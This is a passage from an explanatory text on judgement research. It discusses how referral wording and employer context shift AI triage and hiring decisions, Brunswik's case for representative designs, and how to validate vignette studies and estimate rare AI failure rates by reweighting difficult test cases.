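Part of the shift may come from the judge, if it read cautious wording as less urgent than a patient would. The judge agreed with two researchers at least as often as they agreed with each other, which is reassuring, but the researchers agreed on only 73% of the replies they checked.

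### How a referral is worded

Written cases for doctors and exams usually have a neutral tone. A real referral may describe the patient as anxious or hint that the referring doctor thinks little is wrong. In *AI-Assisted Rheumatology Triage Changes With Referral Framing*, Omar, Naffaa and colleagues (2026) measured how such remarks affect AI triage. Physicians wrote 30 rheumatology vignettes, and the researchers rephrased each one three times. They then made 57 controlled changes to demographics, clinical context and style, and tested five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the resulting cases in more than 200,000 queries.

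Without the changes, the models' answers agreed well with experts' answers (0.869 on a combined score). When the text described the patient as anxious, the models attributed symptoms to psychological causes in 13.1% of answers, compared with 4.5% at baseline. A dismissive remark from the referring doctor made them rate cases as less urgent. Race or ethnicity, socioeconomic status and language barriers had no detectable effect, although the researchers had expected social and demographic details to matter most.

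Because the clinical facts stayed fixed, these results estimate how much weight the models give to cues that a neutral vignette omits. A hospital that tested a model on neutral vignettes could accurately measure the weight it gives to joint swelling and blood tests without learning that the word "anxious" also affects its judgments. The study doesn't show that the models would respond to such words as strongly in real referrals, where an anxious patient's other details may differ too. It also doesn't show that doctors would be unaffected by these words, since no doctors judged the altered versions.

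The finding about demographics needs some caution because the 200,000 queries covered only 30 vignettes. Repeating a query shows how consistently a model answers it, but 30 vignettes may not include the illnesses in which demographics affect the answer. An earlier study by Omar and other colleagues did find demographic effects, using 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 demographic versions. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the nine models in that study more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. The two studies also used different models and asked for different decisions. The rheumatology study therefore doesn't show that wording generally matters more than demographics.

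### Job applicants

Tests for hiring bias usually give an AI model the same CV under different names and compare how often it recommends an interview. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with such a test, using real CVs from information technology workers with the names changed. In every prompt, they told the models not to discriminate. When the prompts included no further details about the employer, four open models showed racial gaps of about two percentage points or less.

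The researchers then added a real company's name, location and description of its culture. Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black applicants rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed these gaps, but they returned when the prompt also said to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Every bias that appeared favoured Black applicants over white applicants or women over men.

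The CVs were the same in both settings, so harder cases don't explain the difference. A change in the overall interview rate could produce the same figures, even if the added details didn't make the models give more weight to race. Similarly, an employer who invites nearly everyone can seem to care less about a foreign name. If a name that suggests a Black applicant adds 0.3 standard deviations to the score, a model that interviews 97% of white applicants will show a gap of 1.5 percentage points. If a more demanding prompt lowers that rate to 50%, the gap will grow to 12 points with the same weight on the name.

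Researchers would have to compare the effect of a name at equal interview rates to tell whether the larger gap comes from a change in the weight the model gives names or from a change in its overall interview rate. The simple test is misleading for an employer in both cases, because applicants would still face the larger gap. But someone trying to fix the model needs to know which change caused it.

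Karvonen and Marks removed the phrases about diversity from Meta's description of its culture, and the bias remained about the same size, so those phrases don't explain its direction. Among 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or sex, its reasoning never mentioned either. The bare prompts may also have looked more like a discrimination test, and models that recognised this might have decided more carefully, but the experiment wasn't designed to detect that.

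Even the fuller prompts differed from real hiring, and they typically lacked a detailed job description. Karvonen and Marks mention a larger study that included job descriptions and found gaps of only 1 to 2%. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 6,007 real American job advertisements and asked 14 models whether to advance paired applicants to a phone interview. The bias reversed direction between older and newer generations of models, so an employer who measures bias in one model can't assume that its replacement will be biased in the same direction.

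Names are only one cue, and employers mostly want to know how a model weighs qualifications. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) studies this with a method close to policy capturing. It uses 210 CVs with controlled changes to the applicants' qualifications, 14 job descriptions, and a regression that also tests whether the effect of missing one required qualification depends on missing another. The resulting weights describe how the model judges constructed applicants, whose qualifications may not be combined as they are in real applications.

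Real applications can show how large the gap between groups would be, but the gap could have several causes. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared several language models with a commercial hiring model on real CVs, after removing personal information. The researchers worked for Eightfold, which sells the commercial model, so they had an interest in the result. They measured fairness partly by comparing how often each system selected people from different groups. If a system selects 20% of one group and 16% of another, the ratio is 0.8, but this could be because the system responds to signs of race or because the groups differ in experience. Changing only the name on the same CV shows how much of the gap comes from the name.

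## How should test cases be chosen and checked against real ones?

Changing only the name on a CV separates the effect of the name from the effects of everything that usually goes with it. A factorial design separates the effects of all the cues at once, but it produces cases that nobody meets in practice, such as the San Diego defendant who had a job, a local family and no criminal record, but for whom the prosecutor wanted bail of $6,250. A representative design avoids such cases, but makes it harder to learn which cues a decision depends on.

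### Brunswik's argument for natural cases

Egon Brunswik, who developed the lens model, thought that breaking up natural combinations of facts could change the very behaviour a researcher wanted to study. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004) illustrate his reasoning with bail in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*. A judge who wants to know whether a defendant will abscond may consider the defendant's ties to the community. If nobody mentions them, the judge may go by age instead, believing that older people are more settled. This works only if age and ties go together, which they don't in a factorial set. A judge who notices this has good reason to stop relying on age, and if that happens, the researcher will record a policy that the judge doesn't follow in court.

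Varying one thing and holding the rest constant has a different fault, which is that it can make two things vary together. In Brunswik's example, people judge the size of objects that are all the same distance away. A larger object then always casts a larger image on the eye, so the experiment can't show whether people respond to the size of the object or the image.

He also accused psychologists of a double standard, because they sampled people carefully but not cases. If 200 judges decide the same two cases, the researcher learns how judges in general treat those two defendants but not how they treat other defendants, and recruiting another 200 judges wouldn't help.

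In 1944 Brunswik tried to follow his own advice. Over four weeks, an experimenter periodically accompanied a student through her day, stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, covering 180 situations in all. Hoffrage and Hertwig quote Brunswik's view that the sample might not represent life perfectly but came closer than any laboratory design could. Brunswik conceded, though, that he had never precisely defined the population of situations he was sampling from.

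Kenneth Hammond, who had studied under Brunswik, proposed a more practical approach in which researchers could bring cases into the laboratory as long as they reproduced the formal properties of the real task: the number of cues, their range, how they correlate and how well each one predicts the outcome. In a 1987 study that Dhami and colleagues treat as a model, Hammond's team asked 21 highway engineers to judge the safety of 40 highways described by ten cues, such as lane width. The team took eight of the cues from official records and measured the other two from videotapes. They could compare the engineers' judgements with seven years of accident figures.

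### How do researchers choose their cases?

By the late 1980s, policy capturing seemed to have produced settled results. Dhami and colleagues cite several reviews, including Brehmer and Brehmer's 1988 review of thirty years of such work, that found much the same pattern across different judges and tasks. People used few cues and weighted them unequally, and a simple sum described their judgements well. The judges were somewhat inconsistent, differed from one another and described their own policies poorly.

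Agreement among so many studies is less reassuring if most used the same kind of cases. Brehmer and Brehmer endorsed reducing the correlations between cues so that researchers could measure each cue's effect. Six years later, in *The Psychology of Linear Judgment Models*, Brehmer (1994) argued that ordinary policy capturing was too limited a basis for understanding judgement and that researchers should describe the task as well as the judge.

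Dhami and colleagues searched the literature up to July 1999 and coded 143 studies to find out what researchers did in practice. They separated studies that cited work in Brunswik's tradition from those that didn't.

| | Brunswik's tradition | Other studies |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 74 | 69 |
| Used real cases | 32 | 13 |
| Used constructed cases | 42 | 56 |
| Constructed cases with a factorial design | 33 | 43 |
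| Constructed cases with natural combinations | 3 | 7 |

Brunswik's followers used real cases more than twice as often as other researchers (43% against 19%). But when they constructed cases, they were no more likely than others to keep the combinations of features found in real ones. Researchers discarded unrealistic cases in only two of the 76 factorial studies, and neither study was by a follower of Brunswik. There is also some doubt about the real cases his followers used, because they didn't explain how they chose them in 12 of their 32 studies.

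Medical researchers have seldom checked answers to vignettes against anything outside the study. *Vignette studies of medical choice and judgement* (2008), a systematic review, found 30 reports published between 1983 and 2005 that used the answers of doctors, nurses or medical students to infer how much weight they gave each cue. Five reports used vignettes built from patient files. Only six compared the answers with an outside standard: three used a guideline, two used patient data and one used a clinical study. Comparing answers with a guideline tests whether doctors weigh a finding correctly, but not whether they weigh it the same way in the clinic.

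The review also found that 20 of the 30 reports did not account for the fact that answers from the same person tend to be alike. Suppose 50 doctors each judge 30 vignettes, and 10% of the variation in their answers comes from stable differences between doctors. The 1,500 answers then estimate the average judgement about as precisely as 385 independent answers would (1,500 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.1)). A researcher who treats all 1,500 as independent will report a margin of error about half as large as it should be.

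### Do the two designs reveal different policies?

Dhami and colleagues found too few studies to tell whether policies inferred from unrepresentative cases predict decisions on real ones. Only nine studies had inferred policies from both representative and unrepresentative cases. Six reported a difference and three didn't.

Seven of the nine studies changed more than the combinations of cues. Ebbesen, Parker and Konecni, for instance, asked 20 students whether it was safe for a car to cross an intersection in various invented situations, then observed 2,058 drivers turning left across real traffic. The students and drivers weighted the cues differently, but the drivers were also different people who had a car to steer and only a moment to decide. The San Diego bail study and the livestock study have the same weakness, since only their unrepresentative cases were written.

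The other two studies kept the presentation the same, and both found differences. William Moore and Morris Holbrook asked 62 students how likely they were to buy 18 cars whose features were uncorrelated. They also asked about a version of the same cars with more plausible combinations of features, with a month between the two tasks. The weights on two of the five features changed, and two further studies gave the same result. But the policies from the two sets predicted the students' ratings of 17 other cars equally well, so the difference in weights mattered little in practice.

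Hammond and Thomas Stewart taught students to estimate foreign investment in invented countries from two cues. They then gave eight students a factorial set and another eight the kind of cases they had trained on. Five of the students with the factorial set departed from a simple weighted sum, while none of the others did. A difference this large would occur by chance in about one in 40 experiments. The result supports Brunswik's worry that unnatural combinations can alter a policy, although students who had just learned a task may be more easily influenced by such combinations than a doctor with twenty years' practice.

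These results qualify the claim in *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* that suitably measured weights should stay the same when the correlations between cues change. That is true if the judge's policy stays the same, but a new set of cases may change the policy.

The studies that reported no difference are not strong evidence against Brunswik either. In one, the same cue mattered most in judgements of real and invented shopping centres, but ten cues were statistically significant for the real centres and only four for the invented ones. Another compared how 19 arbitrators decided hypothetical and real pay disputes, but it could compare only four cues. The studies are too few and too different to show how often a factorial design gives the wrong weights.

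There is much better evidence that choosing cases badly can distort an average. Psychologists had long reported that people are overconfident about their answers to general knowledge questions. When people said they were 90% sure, they were right only about 75% of the time. In 1991 Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting tested whether this was due to the choice of questions. On a selected set, people got 52.9% right, with average confidence of 66.7%. On questions about randomly chosen German cities, people got 71.7% right, with average confidence of 70.8%. Peter Juslin and colleagues later reviewed 130 data sets and found that overconfidence was close to zero when researchers had sampled questions representatively, even after allowing for difficulty. Question writers had apparently favoured questions in which a sensible clue leads to the wrong answer.

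### Compromises between the designs

A researcher can make the cues in test cases correlate less strongly than they do in practice without removing the correlation entirely. Suppose a factorial set combines three levels of joint swelling with three levels of pain, giving nine kinds of patient. Dropping the two strangest kinds, the worst swelling with the least pain and the least swelling with the worst pain, leaves seven. The two cues then correlate 0.5, and estimating their weights with the same precision takes about a third more cases than if they were uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.9 would take about five times as many. Brunswik himself used a reduced set of this kind in 1937, when he left out unrealistic drawings of faces.

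Reconstructed cases keep the natural combinations of features without any calculation, but the researcher still has to decide whose cases to reconstruct. According to the Brunswik Society, Ylva Skånér described turning the records of real heart patients into vignettes at the 2002 meeting in Leeds. Some records came from patients with identified heart failure and others from patients referred to a hospital clinic. Neither group necessarily resembled the patients a given doctor sees. The team studying chest pain would have struggled to choose one set of cases equally typical for general practitioners, cardiologists and specialists in the care of older people.

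Constructed cases can also imitate natural correlations. A researcher measures the averages, spreads and correlations of the cues in past records, then has a computer generate new cases to match. Individual cases may still make no sense, even when the correlation between every pair of cues is right. For example, a set that reproduces the correlation between age and years of employment may include a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job, so someone who knows the work should look through the cases.

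Another option is to use two sets of cases, as Jörg Rieskamp and Hoffrage did in a 1999 study of which of eight strategies people use to pick the most profitable of four companies. They first drew 30 groups of companies at random from 70 real ones. On these, any two strategies made the same prediction 92% of the time on average, and each strategy correctly predicted between 79% and 83% of people's choices. The researchers then selected 30 groups on which the strategies disagreed more often. On these, the strategies correctly predicted between 33% and 66% of choices, so the researchers could tell the best from the worst.

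Using only the selected set would have made every strategy look poor, with an average success rate of 51% instead of 81%. Researchers can use the random set to measure how well a strategy predicts ordinary decisions and the selected set to identify which strategy is in use. They should report the two results separately, because an average over all 60 groups would depend on how many of each kind they included.

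Dhami and colleagues suggest that representative sets would be easier to use if decisions were modelled with simple rules, such as deciding on the first cue that settles the matter, because regression works poorly when cues are correlated. Simple rules do avoid that problem, but researchers still need cases on which the candidate policies disagree. Rieskamp and Hoffrage's strategies included rules of this kind, and the random set could not distinguish between the strategies.

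### Checking a set of cases, step by step

Whichever design a researcher uses, the answers are still answers to hypothetical cases. Testing them against real decisions takes six steps:

1. Define the real cases that the conclusion should cover, and select some of them at random.
2. Record the decision in each case and the cues that the decision maker had at the time. Someone other than the analyst should keep the decisions.
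3. Some weeks later, give the same people written versions of half the cases. Add duplicates to measure consistency, and a few plausible cases in which the cues conflict.
4. Fit a policy to each person's written answers, and use it to predict that person's real decisions in the other half of the cases. Make the same predictions with a rival policy.
5. Freeze the predictions, and state how large an error would count as failure, before the analyst sees any real decisions.
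6. Compare the predictions with the decisions, and the written answers with the real decisions in the first half.

The written task should require the same kind of answer as the real one. Dhami and colleagues criticise a study that asked doctors to rate how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol drug, when in practice a doctor either prescribes it or doesn't.

The number of real cases limits how precisely a researcher can measure the predictions' accuracy. If the predictions match 90 of 100 decisions, the margin of error is about six percentage points. Reducing it to two points at the same match rate would require nearly 900 cases.

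A policy fitted to written cases will usually predict real decisions less accurately than answers to new written cases. To interpret the drop, the analyst needs a baseline: how well a policy fitted to some of the real decisions predicts the rest. Suppose a policy fitted to a doctor's written answers correlates 0.85 with that doctor's answers to new written cases but only 0.60 with the doctor's clinic ratings. If a policy fitted to some of the clinic ratings correlates only 0.62 with the rest, the clinic ratings are harder to predict, perhaps because the doctor is less consistent there or uses something that the records omit. If that correlation is 0.80, the more likely explanation is that the doctor follows a different policy in the clinic.

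Correlations also have to share the comparison with levels. A simple way to check both is to fit a line to the real ratings:

real rating = a + b × predicted rating

If the predictions are right on average at every level, the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. Suppose the predictions for three groups of patients are 30, 50 and 70, and the real average ratings are 45, 55 and 65. The correlation between these averages is perfect, but a is 30 and b is 0.5. The doctor rates mildly ill patients higher in the clinic than on paper, and severely ill patients lower. A hospital that gave urgent treatment to everyone with a predicted rating of 70 or more would include patients the doctor rates at only about 65 in the clinic.

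Predictions should be frozen before the analyst sees the real decisions. An analyst who already knows them can adjust many harmless-looking choices, such as which cues to include or how to treat missing information, until the policy fits. OpenAI's researchers registered forecasts before GPT-5.4's release for this reason, and the later versions of their analysis gave noticeably different results.

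Each new set of paper cases needs its own validation, even if an earlier set passed. Kirwan had made this point at the Leeds meeting, and Tom Stewart generalized it, saying that environmental validity is "the property of a study, not of a methodology". Changing the illness, the doctors or the way they give their answers can change how the doctors use the cues. An AI developer has to repeat the check for each new model, because it may follow a different policy from the old one on the same conversations.

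### How many cases does it take to find a rare failure?

Even a representative sample may contain none of the cases that matter most. In a computer simulation of group decisions, Torsten Reimer and Hoffrage looked for situations in which group members would choose wrongly if each used only what they knew, but correctly if they pooled their information. Only 456 of 300,000 random situations (0.15%) fit this description, so researchers who want to study such situations have to create them.

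Some failures of AI models are far rarer than that. Suppose a model fails in a proportion p of real cases, and a developer tests n cases drawn at random. The chance of seeing no failures is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the rate at which the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is 0.05. For large n, that rate is about 3/n. A developer who sees no failures in a million cases can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the model fails in no more than about three cases per million. If people then use the model 100 million times, that limit still permits about 300 failures.

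A failure that occurs once in ten million cases will probably not appear in the test at all. The chance that it does is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095

A developer who tests one million cases has roughly a 10% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million cases. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would take about 30 million cases. By the same arithmetic, a doctor who makes no dangerous mistake on 50 written patient cases could still make one in nearly 6% of such cases.

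These limits hold only if the cases are independent and the developer notices every failure. If the grader misses half the failures and none are found in a million cases, the true rate could be as high as six per million instead of three. And if the million cases come from a thousand conversations, each repeated a thousand times, the test provides a lot of evidence about those conversations but little about others.

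### Reweighting difficult cases

Developers can find rare failures sooner by testing more of the cases in which they expect them. The raw failure rate will then be too high, but they can correct it if they know how common those cases are in real use:

overall rate = (share of difficult cases × failure rate in them) + (share of ordinary cases × failure rate in them)

For example, suppose one real case in 1,000 contains conflicting instructions, and a model fails only in these cases, at a rate of one in 10,000. Its overall failure rate is then one in ten million. A random test of a million cases would include only about 1,000 with conflicting instructions, so it would have about a 10% chance of revealing the failure. If the developer instead included 100,000 such cases in the million, the test should produce about ten failures.

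To estimate the failure rate in real use, the developer weights each test case by its kind's share of real use divided by its kind's share of the test. The difficult cases make up 0.1% of real use and 10% of the test, so each gets a weight of 0.01. If a million test cases produce ten failures, all in difficult cases, those failures count as 0.1 of a failure, and the estimated rate is one in ten million. Without the weights, the estimate would be ten per million, which is 100 times too high.

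The estimate is good for failures caused by conflicting instructions but gives little information about failures with other causes. Although none of the 900,000 ordinary cases failed, the failure rate among such cases could still be about 3.3 per million. A single failure among the 900,000 would have a weight of 1.11 and raise the overall estimate from 0.1 to about 1.2 per million. Testing additional difficult cases would not reduce this uncertainty.

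Reweighting also requires a random sample within each kind of case. The difficult prompts that OpenAI uses before its launches don't meet this condition, because they are messages on which earlier models had already misbehaved. Nobody knows what share of real messages they represent, so they can't be weighted correctly. Constructed cases that never occur in practice have a weight of zero, so they can't contribute to an estimate of how often a model fails, though they can help show which cues it responds to.

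The same correction works for doctors. If half the patients in a test set had conflicting findings, the doctor who switches from joints to pain would seem to make the same decision for only about 70% of patients. Weighting patients with conflicting findings by their actual share of the clinic, 14%, brings the figure back to 91%. A researcher can therefore include enough conflicting cases to detect the switch and still report how rarely it would change a decision in that clinic.
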